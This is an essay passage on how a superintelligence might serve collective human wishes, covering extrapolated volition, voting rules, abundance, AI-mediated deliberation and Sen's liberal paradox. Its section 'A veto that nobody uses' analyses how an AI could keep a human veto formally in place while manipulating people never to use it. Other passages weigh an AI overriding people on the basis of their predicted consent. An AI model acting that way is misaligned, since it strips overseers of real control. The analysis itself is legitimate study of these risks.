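Yudkowsky defended something like the second verdict in a mailing-list post. He argued that an AI of this kind is "transparent" if it works correctly. In his view, starting the AI is how humanity's extrapolated wishes take effect, so the AI isn't an outside party trying to satisfy them.

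The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked a political version of this reasoning in a passage that appears in the Open University's *The misuse of the concept of positive liberty*. Berlin accepts that it can be justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he objects to the claim that they have therefore chosen it and are not being coerced. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. In the course's example, a government that adds fluoride to the water of people who don't want it, for the good of their teeth, is acting paternalistically. If the government adds that their rational selves have chosen fluoride, it is making the claim Berlin objected to.

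Berlin's objection is partly historical. He thought that Nazi and communist states had oppressed people in the name of their "real" wishes, and those states had no special insight into what anyone would want on reflection. A superintelligence might have that insight. But accurate prediction doesn't answer the rest of his objection, because 20 people who would agree to water treatment if they took a course in biology still haven't agreed to it. Berlin seems to be right about this, so the AI overrides them if it treats their water, even if the treatment does them good.

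That doesn't show the AI acts wrongly, and following stated wishes to the letter can be worse. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it when he insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred hopes to outgrow that hatred, and if he did, he would be horrified by the killing, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. An AI that refused to help would override Fred's stated decision, and hardly anyone would mind. But Steve's safety alone justifies the refusal, so the example supports extrapolation less than it first appears to.

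If an AI is right that the 20 would agree once they understood the biology, it can often avoid the dispute by teaching them the biology and waiting for them to say yes. If they still refuse, either the AI predicted wrongly or it assumed changes in them beyond understanding the facts. So acting on extrapolated wishes without asking is easiest to defend when people would agree after an explanation, which is also when it is least necessary. The exceptions are people who can't answer, such as babies, and emergencies in which someone would die before the AI finished explaining.

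### A veto that nobody uses

Consent after an explanation means less if the AI chose the explanation for its effect on the listener. So far we have assumed that the AI is faithful and doesn't try to change what voters want. Without that assumption, the AI could leave every veto formally in place and persuade people never to use one.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a benevolent goal may give an AI a reason to keep people from using their veto. Suppose complete success is worth 100 to the AI, and there is a one-in-ten chance that people will use the veto and reduce that value by 50. The AI then expects only 95, so anything that makes a veto less likely is worth up to 5 to it, whatever its goal is. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't gain by killing people, but its goal need not stop it from ensuring that nobody ever uses the veto, even though the veto still exists.

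This argument assumes that the AI treats its goal as settled, which for Clark includes seeing no value in correction. The AI doesn't expect an override to reveal anything about what it ought to be doing, or to catch mistakes in how it is doing it. If it did, the conclusion could reverse. Suppose each override sets the AI's goal back by 50 units but prevents an average of 60 units of damage from the AI's own errors. The AI then gains an average of 10 units from each override and has a reason to keep the veto working. Clark says it is contested how common settled goals are in practice, so the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't show how strong it would be in any real system.

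The AI's incentive to reduce the chance of a veto also shrinks as that chance falls. Once the chance has fallen from one in ten to one in 100, removing the remaining risk is worth only 0.5, and the AI would stop if removing it meant giving up more than that.

Clark argues that a goal of human welfare would barely count the loss of real control as a harm, because the people who hold the veto are usually a tiny part of the population whose welfare counts. If 8,000 officials hold it on behalf of eight billion people, they are one person in a million. Even if they lost everything that makes their lives worth living, total welfare would fall by only about a millionth. This argument fails if the AI may never manipulate anyone, whatever the benefit, or if living under a power that nobody can check is bad for everyone, including people who never held a veto.

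Giving everybody a veto might only shift the harm from a few officials to the people who are likely to object, since the AI would need to influence only them. There may not be many of them.

A veto can protect people even if they never use it, as when the AI proposes only things that nobody minds or pays people enough that they are glad to agree. But it is hollow if someone who wanted to object wouldn't find out in time, or couldn't refuse without losing the food and medicine that the AI supplies. It is also hollow if the AI has already influenced people so that they no longer want to object. This last case is the hardest to detect because nobody complains. The definition used so far doesn't count it as an override under any rule. A definition that covers hollow vetoes therefore has to consider how people came to have their wishes as well as whether the AI followed them.

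Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that institutions lose legitimacy when somebody bypasses the channels through which people participate or makes them ineffective. People then resist or withdraw, and cooperation breaks down. This tends to cause trouble for humans in charge, but it is weak protection against a superintelligence, which may not need people's cooperation and may have left them with no wish to resist.

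### Choosing the rule

If overriding people means breaking a decision rule, somebody has to choose that rule first, and the choice seems to need a rule of its own. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this regress in 1962. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Barberà and Jackson look for "self-stable" rules, which people voting under them would not replace.

In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, ten people will vote on proposals they haven't seen yet. Six are reformers, who each have a 99 per cent chance of supporting any change, and four are conservatives, who each have a 1 per cent chance. Everyone wants the threshold that will most often give them their way. The reformers prefer a threshold of four votes. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly four of the six reformers, so any given reformer is probably among them. If only three support it, any given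 reformer probably isn't. By similar reasoning, the conservatives prefer a threshold of eight.

Suppose the group starts with majority rule, which requires six votes. The six reformers vote to lower the threshold to four. But four votes are now enough to change the threshold again, so the four conservatives raise it to eight. The reformers don't have the eight votes needed to undo this, so they end up with a rule they like less than majority rule. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable here.

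Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another example, three of five people are equally likely to support or oppose a change, and the other two are more conservative. If a change needs three votes, the first three vote to lower the threshold to two. The other two then vote to raise it back to three.

A separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule can solve the problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business is always stable if people can change it only unanimously. Majority rule satisfies the largest number of people on average, so any other threshold that helps some of them must hurt someone else, who will veto the change. Requiring two thirds isn't always enough. In a group of 16, 11 reformers have more than two thirds of the votes and would use them to lower the threshold.

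A voting threshold gives weak protection if a lower threshold is enough to change it. California required a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 reduced it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

### Does unanimity have a special claim at the first step?

If everyone agrees on a rule, the regress stops. That rule would win under majority rule, a nine-tenths rule or unanimity, so nobody has to decide which of those to use. No lower level of support has this property. This seems to be the best argument for seeking unanimity at the first step, and it doesn't depend on unanimity being a good rule for anything else.

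Agreement may also be easier to reach on a rule than on particular decisions. In an analogy from Arbital, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program their own figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the answer by a method they trust. This is easier before anyone has seen the answer, because builders who look at the result first may be tempted to overrule it. In another Arbital example, ancient Greeks build such a system and are horrified to see that the future it has chosen has no glorious deaths in battle.

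Unanimous support for a rule is different from requiring unanimity before adopting one. If eight billion people fail to agree, the people who built the machine will probably decide what happens. People would also have to agree on whose wishes count, and for how much. One commenter on Arbital's outline points out that someone rich might prefer weights based on present influence, and that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, which is a poor way to secure their cooperation.

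Self-stability isn't much of an argument for unanimity either. Barberà and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions last, without judging which are better. They also consider only rules that count everybody equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction. Dictatorship is then the only rule that survives a vote on itself, if each person is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal and people who don't care about a change of rule may vote for it anyway. If people who don't care always vote to keep the existing rule, some other rules can survive too.

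Requiring unanimity to change the rule doesn't exclude dictatorship. Gafni shows that, under this requirement, a rule lasts exactly when no alternative would make everyone better off. Dictatorship meets this condition because the dictator always gets their way and so can't gain from a change. A unanimity requirement would therefore protect a tyrannical rule for a superintelligence just as well as a good one.

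A stricter rule for changing a good decision rule might not even protect it. Gafni warns that whoever controls ordinary decisions also controls budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and can use them to make the stricter rule a "dead letter". Suppose a majority directs the superintelligence's everyday decisions, but changing majority rule itself requires everyone's consent. Without changing the rule, the majority could tell the superintelligence to delay counting some people's votes or to spend nothing on reaching remote voters. Majority rule would then no longer work, even though everyone could still veto changes to it.

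If people disagree, the builders can't avoid imposing something. Arbital argues that this doesn't justify imposing whatever they like, because some ways of choosing are more selfish than others. A team that gives everyone on Earth an equal say still decides a great deal on other people's behalf, but it acts less selfishly than a team that makes itself the dictator.

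## Whether abundance could make unanimous agreement achievable

If everyone supported one decision rule, nobody would have to impose it. Unanimous agreement among eight billion people seems unachievable, but a superintelligence might make it more likely. It could make people so much richer that few would have a reason to object, and it could search through far more proposals than human negotiators can.

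### A thousand times as much to share

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the prospect of enormous growth changes what people have reason to fight over. If two parties each hold half of the resources and the total never changes, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows a thousandfold, one party can take far more than half and still leave the other much richer than before.

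The talk and a later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, assume for illustration that utility is the logarithm of what a party holds, so each doubling adds the same utility. If the parties split a thousand units evenly, each has 1,000 times its original holding, a gain of ln 1,000 = 6.91. A party that takes 90 per cent has 1,800 times as much as it started with, a gain of ln 1,800 = 7.50. Taking 90 per cent instead of half therefore increases the gain by only about 9 per cent.

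| Total resources | Each party's gain from an even split | Gain from taking 90 per cent | Gain for the party left with 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50 per cent growth | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold growth | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

The last column matters most for unanimity. After 50 per cent growth, a party that started with half the total needs a third of the new total to be no worse off. After thousandfold growth, it needs only one part in 2,000, so almost any division would be a Pareto improvement.

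But taking 90 per cent instead of half is still worth an extra 0.59 in every row. Growth reduces the risk that a grab justifies. Suppose a failed grab leaves a party with what it had at the start. After 50 per cent growth, trying makes sense if the chance of success is above 41 per cent, but after thousandfold growth the chance has to be above 92 per cent. Drexler relies on the risk of failure when he argues that a party does best by aiming for a division that others find reasonably fair. That risk would mostly disappear for a party that could order a superintelligence to take 90 per cent.

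Drexler concedes in a footnote that logarithmic utility is unrealistic over such a wide range. It makes a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Most people who now live on $100,000 would care far more about the first. If so, 0.59 overstates how much the larger share would tempt people today, which helps his argument.

The argument also depends on when people decide. Drexler says they must face what is in effect a single choice about the whole expansion. If instead the total doubles ten times, and two parties with equal shares bargain afresh over each doubling, an even split of one doubling is worth 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to each party. Taking 90 per cent of the doubled total would increase that gain by 85 per cent. At the world's usual growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, thousandfold growth takes two centuries, and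 people don't bargain over that long a period at once. A superintelligence might compress the growth into a period that people could plan for.

Even so, Drexler doesn't claim that everyone would agree. The talk describes futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer, and the article describes futures in which "(almost) everyone" is better off. That would satisfy a nine-tenths rule. But if "almost everyone" means 99.99 per cent of humanity, any one of the remaining 800,000 people could block the plan under a unanimity rule. The two parties could also be countries, and a country can become a thousand times richer while some of its citizens get nothing.

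In another footnote, Drexler sets aside the upheaval such powerful technology would bring. He thinks it is moot in practice whether any realistic future is better overall than the present. The question matters under a unanimity rule, because anyone who prefers their present life, with its familiar work and neighbours, can veto the change however rich it would make them.

### Searching for a proposal that nobody rejects

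Even if some plan would suit everyone, somebody has to find it. Suppose five people each accept half of all proposals, independently of one another. One proposal in 32 then suits all five, so a mediator who drafts a single proposal has a 3 per cent chance of success. If a machine drafts 32, the chance that at least one suits everybody rises to 64 per cent. Random drafting soon becomes impractical as the group grows, since only about one proposal in 10³⁰ would suit 100 such people. For large groups, a machine would have to use what it knows about people's wishes to direct the search.

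*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an early system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five privately wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements the group might endorse, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the best drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

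In 75 of the groups, the researchers trained one member to act as a mediator and offered that person a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. Groups also ended up less divided than they began.

None of this required unanimity, because the system picks its winning draft with a voting rule that can pass over an unhappy member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that designers can change this rule, and that researchers working on a predecessor tried one based only on the most dissenting person's view, which is closer to requiring unanimity. Endorsing a paragraph about the voting age is also easier than accepting a decision you have to live with.

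Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, tried similar methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders submitted statements and voted on each other's. One method for choosing among the statements scored each by its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 60 per cent support on both sides would beat one with 95 per cent on one side and 20 per cent on the other. A language model turned the most widely supported ideas into joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and each joint statement won the agreement of at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side. That is a high level of agreement for wartime, but the participants already worked for peace, and up to 16 per cent of a side still didn't agree.

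An experiment on disputes comes closer to unanimity rule, because either side could refuse a deal. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people each played a seller arguing with the buyer of a basketball jersey about a refund, two hostile reviews and who should apologise. Some had an AI mediator, some an untrained human mediator and some none. The mediators could see what each side cared about most. AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of their opportunities, and human mediators at 7 per cent.

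| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sellers earned a bonus only if they made a deal, yet about half of the disputes ended without one. An older language model played the buyer, so some of the failures may be due to its behaviour rather than human stubbornness. Still, if two parties often reject deals that would pay them both, finding a Pareto improvement won't be enough to get eight billion people to accept it.

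AI might also help by preparing people to talk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. These participants then had better discussions, in groups of three, than those who had watched an unrelated video, by about a third of a standard deviation. The improvement was largest where people disagreed. But the researchers measured the quality of the discussion, including how well people justified their views, and good discussions can end in disagreement.

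All of these methods take up people's time. If everyone on Earth spent one minute on each of 3,000 proposals, each person would spend 50 hours. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

However, such representatives might agree more readily than the people they represent. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with groups of AI agents, each starting from one participant's initial answer. Depending on the scoring method, 24 to 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus. In two closer comparisons, the AI groups reached it 34 to 44 percentage points more often. A superintelligence would presumably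 predict people better than these agents did, but overestimating agreement would be dangerous, because the machine would act on consent that people never gave.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what silence means. About a fifth of Shao's human participants never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports another study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join discussions run by an AI. Participants in such discussions may agree unanimously only because the sceptics, who were likely to object, stayed away.

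### The odds of eight billion people agreeing

If each of n people independently objects to a proposal with probability p, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. With eight billion people and a one-in-a-billion chance that each objects, this is e⁻⁸, the earlier figure of about 1 in 3,000. A superintelligence could improve the odds by trying more proposals. The last column below assumes that each person's reactions to different proposals are independent.

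| Chance that each person objects | Average number of objectors | Chance that nobody objects | Proposals needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 45% | about 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | e⁻⁸⁰ | about 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

A machine that tried a trillion proposals a second would probably succeed at once in the first two cases. In the third, it would need more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Search is therefore useful only if objections are already extremely rare. Abundance could help make them rare by letting the machine offer nearly everyone something they wanted.

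The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since people who share a religion or a way of life often object to the same things. Suppose humanity consists of 8,000 communities of a million people, and everyone in a community always reacts alike. If each person's chance of objecting is still one in 100 million, a proposal has 80 objectors on average, as before. But only about one proposal in 12,500 has any objectors, and it has at least a million. The chance that nobody objects to a given proposal is therefore 99.992 per cent, compared with e⁻⁸⁰ if people object independently.

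This works only if the members of each community react exactly alike. If each person also has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of objecting for some private reason, the chance of unanimity falls back to about 1 in 3,000, so eccentrics matter far more under unanimity than under any other rule.

Unanimity is harder to reach if someone who objects to one proposal is likely to object to others. If eight people would object to anything a superintelligence did, its three-thousandth proposal would fail just like its first.

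### If every action makes somebody worse off

Cederborg thinks such people exist. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* responds to a proposed fix for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that would let people's delegates bargain only over Pareto improvements. Cederborg objects that they would have nothing to bargain over, because anything an AI does, including nothing, makes somebody worse off.

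If he is right, neither abundance nor search can produce unanimous agreement. A machine could search a trillion options, and each would be unacceptable either to Bob, who insists on punishing heretics, or to a heretic who refuses to be punished.

Whether inaction can make anyone worse off depends on the baseline. An AI that exists but does nothing can be worse than no AI for someone like Bob, who cares about who holds power. If the baseline is instead an inactive AI, doing nothing can't make anyone worse off. But an action that helps everybody else may still offend someone, so changing the baseline guarantees only that the AI is allowed to do nothing.

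Cederborg supports his claim about what people are like with examples rather than surveys. It seems likely to be true of the wishes people hold today. The main reply is that such wishes would disappear under extrapolation. In one of Arbital's examples, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. In another, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but would stop after seeing from a printout of their emotions how bitter they were towards people who wear such shoes.

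Unanimity, though, would require extrapolation to lead *everyone* who holds such a wish to give it up. Suppose a million people hold one, and each independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of giving it up on reflection. About 100 of them would keep it. For even a 50 per cent chance that all of them gave it up, each person's chance of keeping it would have to be below about one in 1.4 million.

People might also change their minds together. If a million people want revenge because they believe the same false story, they could all drop that wish when they learn the truth. But if they want revenge because they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, they may have no false belief to correct. So the reply is much stronger against wishes based on mistakes than wishes based on values.

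Reflection could even create new disagreements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people's moral views to walkers setting off from one spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People may agree as much as they do partly because they have done little moral reflection so far.

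Another reason is that people with very unusual views find it harder to trade and cooperate with others. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most of its members now disapprove of polygamy. Abundance would probably weaken this kind of pressure, since people who need little from their neighbours have less reason to conform.

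### Which wishes more resources can satisfy

| Kind of wish | Example | Can abundance satisfy everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Enough food, medicine and living space | Yes, if the machine shares the gains |
| Linear in resources | As many happy lives as possible | Everyone can have more, but never enough |
| Positional | Being the richest person in town | No, if two people want the same position |
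| About others | Wanting heretics punished | No, if the others refuse |

Abundance helps people agree most when their wishes can be completely satisfied, especially wishes for things like films or medical knowledge, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. These wishes also produce much of today's moral agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different ideals all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of both, the remaining choices are about what to use them for. One person may want undifferentiated bliss and another a life full of projects and ambitions, and better medicine no longer brings both of them closer to what they want.

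If people value every extra unit of resources equally, taking 90 per cent instead of half after thousandfold growth would increase their gain by 80 per cent. Trying to seize the larger share would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 56 per cent. An even split of the thousand units would still be a Pareto improvement, so both parties could accept it under a unanimity rule, but they would have much more reason to fight over the shares.

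People with linear wishes could also gain by pooling their resources, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains. Suppose a million people would each spend everything they had on simulations of themselves. They also all value something called consensium, but only a thousandth as much per unit. If they all buy consensium instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. This gain comes from the number of people who take part, so it doesn't require growth. But it does require a good that everyone values, and people like Bob might not value the same goods as everybody else.

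Wishes about one's rank relative to others are less of an obstacle to unanimity than they seem, because if everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold, everyone keeps the same rank. In Drexler's version, the billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have orbital spacecraft. Someone at the bottom who wanted to overtake the rich would be disappointed, but would rank no lower than before.

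People may also accept a lower relative position if they gain enough in other ways. In Drexler's example, the party left with 10 per cent falls from equality to a ninth of the other's wealth. If it measures its position by the logarithm of that ratio, it loses ln 9 = 2.20. It gains 5.30 from being richer, so it is better off overall unless it cares about the ratio more than 2.4 times as much as about its own wealth. A party might reasonably fear a neighbour with nine times its resources, though Drexler thinks sufficiently good defences could remove the danger. He accepts that a desire for power over other people remains a problem.

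Wishes about other people are the hardest to satisfy, because sometimes only another person can grant them. In one of Hale and Gratch's disputes, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed, but they then argued over an apology. A superintelligence could give them both as many jerseys as they wanted, but it couldn't make either of them sorry without changing that person's mind.

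Abundance could sometimes compensate people for what they don't get, but it may do most for unanimity when people decide before they are rich. Suppose Ben hates the idea of a machine running the world, but would put up with it in return for becoming a thousand times richer. If the machine offers him both together, he accepts. If he is already that rich when he has to decide, he will be rich whether or not the machine runs the world, and another fortune may mean little to him.

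## Sen's liberal paradox and preferences about how others live

No matter how rich a superintelligence made everyone, it could still face contradictory instructions because of nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, apart from any effect on one's own life. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that these preferences can make two mild demands incompatible. One is that people should decide some private matters for themselves. The other is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the less preferred outcome shouldn't happen while the preferred one is possible.

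Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, begins with the common objection that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls and most of your neighbours want them white, you should still get pink ones. Sen proved that no decision rule can protect even two people in this way if it also meets two other conditions. The three conditions are:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of preferences (universal domain).
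- It never chooses an outcome if everybody prefers another available one (the Pareto condition).
- It lets at least two people each decide one private matter (minimal liberalism).

Two outcomes may differ only in something personal to you, such as the colour of your walls. In Sen's sense, you decide that private matter if the rule never chooses the outcome you like less when the other is available.

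### One book and two readers

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries had banned as obscene. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would rather Prude had to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
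| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each possible choice breaks one of the conditions:

1. If Prude reads the book, the rule overrides him on a private matter, because he would rather not read it and nothing else would change.
2. If nobody reads it, the rule overrides Lewd in the same way, because he would rather read it.
3. If Lewd reads it, the rule violates the Pareto condition, because both of them would rather Prude read it.

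So "nobody" beats "Prude", "Prude" beats "Lewd", and "Lewd" beats "nobody". This is a cycle like the one in Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes, but here no majority outvotes anyone.

The conflict doesn't depend on the book example. Suppose Ana decides between outcomes *a* and *b*, and Ben between *c* and *d*. From best to worst, Ana ranks them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and Ben ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ana's choice rules out *b* and Ben's rules out *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, so if everyone else does too, the Pareto condition rules out *c* and *a*, and nothing is left. Some rankings also produce the conflict when the two pairs share an outcome, as in the book example.

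### When rights conflict on their own

Allan Gibbard found a stronger paradox in 1974, in which people's rights contradict each other even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Ana and Ben can each paint their own house pink or white. Ana wants her house to match Ben's, but Ben wants his to differ from hers.

| Ana's house | Ben's house | Who would rather repaint their own house |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink | Ben |
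| Pink | White | Ana |
| White | White | Ben |
| White | Pink | Ana |

If each of them has the last word on their own house, the rule can't choose any of the four combinations.

Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, explains when people's rights can conflict. Each right lets one person decide between a pair of outcomes. If pairs belonging to different people form a loop, some set of preferences will make their rights contradict each other. If there is no such loop, the rights are "coherent" and can all be respected whatever people prefer. Coherence doesn't solve Sen's paradox, though. Prude's and Lewd's rights are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the Pareto condition is added.

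Gibbard considered counting a person's preference about their own affairs only if it is unconditional. Ana wants pink only when Ben has pink, and Ben's preference also depends on Ana's colour, so neither could insist on a colour, and the rule could pick any combination.

But unconditional preferences can still conflict with unanimity. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Whatever the other does, Prude would rather not read his and Lewd would rather read his. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. The economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the choice he prefers, but both like the outcome less than if they had both chosen differently.

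### What a superintelligence would have to give up

A superintelligence told to respect private spheres and to take every Pareto improvement would therefore sometimes have to break one of those instructions. If Lewd is reading, both men would be happier if the machine gave the book to Prude. Prude would then put it down, Lewd would pick it up, and the same improvement would be available again. The machine can either leave the book with Lewd and pass up the improvement, or override somebody's choice about his own reading.

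The problem comes from requiring the machine to make every Pareto improvement. An instruction to make *only* Pareto improvements wouldn't cause it, because the machine could leave the book where it was.

Sen's theorem doesn't show how common such cases would be. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so if one pair in a trillion resembled Prude and Lewd, there would be 32 million such pairs. But giving Prude the book is a Pareto improvement only if nobody else minds, so a single stranger who would rather Lewd read it would remove the conflict. The paradox would probably arise more often between spouses or neighbours than in the disputes that divide humanity.

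Prude and Lewd's agreement is also limited to a ranking. Prude wants to keep the book away from Lewd, while Lewd wants it to corrupt Prude. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that thinking about the paradox can change how people interpret "preference" and "unanimity". If people can agree on an outcome for opposite reasons, their agreement is weaker evidence that the outcome is good for them.

### Giving up a right

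Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity, and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's own solution as making rights alienable, so people can give them up. Prude has the right not to read the book. But if he uses that right, Lewd will read the book instead, which Prude thinks is worse. So Prude has no reason to insist on his right, and he reads the book.

People disagree about whether this result is illiberal. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) says that the two men would agree to it because each feels so strongly, and that Sen considers it illiberal even though the Pareto principle supports it. If they really made such a deal, it is hard to see what would be illiberal about it, since people take jobs that require them to read things they would rather not.

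It is doubtful that a superintelligence can infer the deal from their preferences. It could work out that Prude would do better by giving up his right, and then hand him the book without asking, but he wouldn't have given up the right himself. If it asks and he refuses out of principle, Lewd reads the book and it has to forgo the Pareto improvement.

Even a real deal would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude's best move is to leave it on a shelf and say he has read it. Somebody would have to watch him to make sure he read it. A superintelligence could easily do that, but it would then be policing what the right was supposed to keep private.

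### Withdrawing a wish

Sen proposed in 1976 that some preferences shouldn't count, even if everybody shares them. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a person is a "liberal" if they ask the system to count only their preferences that are compatible with everyone's choices about their own private matters. Lewd's choice ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude's ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd's preference that Prude read the book instead of him contradicts that combined order. If Lewd is a liberal, he withdraws it but keeps his preference for reading the book himself over nobody reading it. The two men then no longer count as unanimous in preferring that Prude read the book, so Lewd reads it.

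The proposal needs only one liberal, because one missing wish is enough to break unanimity. That liberal can even be a stranger. If Cleo has never met either man but asks the system to discount any wish of hers that conflicts with their private choices, the Pareto condition no longer applies to their case. Her request affects people she doesn't know, but it only leaves each man to decide about his own reading and doesn't let her impose anything on them.

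Suzumura allows for "passive" liberals, who know only that they want to be liberal. They don't have to know everyone's private choices, because a well-informed umpire works out which of their wishes to discount. A superintelligence could plausibly do this job for billions of people. But the umpire has some discretion, because private choices rarely determine a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose everybody prefers a bridge to a tunnel, and nobody's private choices bear on the matter. The umpire could still pick a ranking that puts the tunnel first, discount the liberals' wish for a bridge and build the tunnel. So designers would need to let the umpire discount only wishes that conflict with somebody's rights.

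This solution protects private choices but gives up some Pareto improvements, since both men would still rather Prude read the book than Lewd. That tradeoff seems right when the improvement means making someone do what he doesn't want to do.

Suzumura also offers a solution that limits rights instead. If the system can compare how well off different people are, it can restrict the use of rights by John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off. A modified version of the liberal condition is then compatible with the Pareto condition. But people would probably want firmer control over their own minds than they would get from a right that depends on who is worst off.

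### Rights as limits and as moves

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights shouldn't rank outcomes. People use their rights to settle some features of the world, and society chooses among the possibilities that remain. If Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, only one outcome is left, so society has nothing to rank and no cycle arises. A superintelligence following this approach would look for Pareto improvements only among the options that people's private choices left open.

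Suzumura credits Nozick's observation with inspiring later theories that describe rights as permitted moves in a game. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) proposed one of these, arguing that Sen's definition often fails to match what people ordinarily mean by a right. For example, suppose Ana and Ben buy paint for their houses at the same time, each without knowing what the other will choose. Ana picks pink because she guesses that Ben will, but he picks white, and she would then rather have white too. Under Sen's definition, this violates her right, because society has chosen the outcome she likes less in her own private matter. But nobody stopped her from painting her house any colour she liked.

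This account is more natural, and it removes Gibbard's contradiction, because two people can both be free to paint even if they can't both get the combination they want. Sen's contradiction remains. If each man is free to read the book or not, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. So a machine still can't both respect their choices and make every Pareto improvement.

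Describing rights as moves also leaves out some of the protection people would need from a superintelligence. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, distinguish active rights, such as the right to criticise the government, from passive ones, such as the right not to be arrested without a warrant. A passive right forbids other people from doing something, rather than permitting its holder to act. The right not to have a machine alter your mind is passive, so designers would have to write it as a limit on the machine's moves rather than as an extra move for you.

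Some of these limits depend on motive. As Pattanaik and Xu point out, the right to criticise the government forbids the authorities to punish you *for* criticising them, while the right not to be arrested without a warrant holds whatever their reasons. If a superintelligence stops funding its critics' research, we need to know why before we can tell whether it violated their right to criticise it.

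### Filtering people's preferences

A more radical solution is to remove the troublesome preferences before applying any rule. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences, and Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, calls the general idea "laundering preferences". If the machine ignores every wish about other people's reading, only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it remain. Giving the book to Lewd satisfies both, so the paradox disappears.

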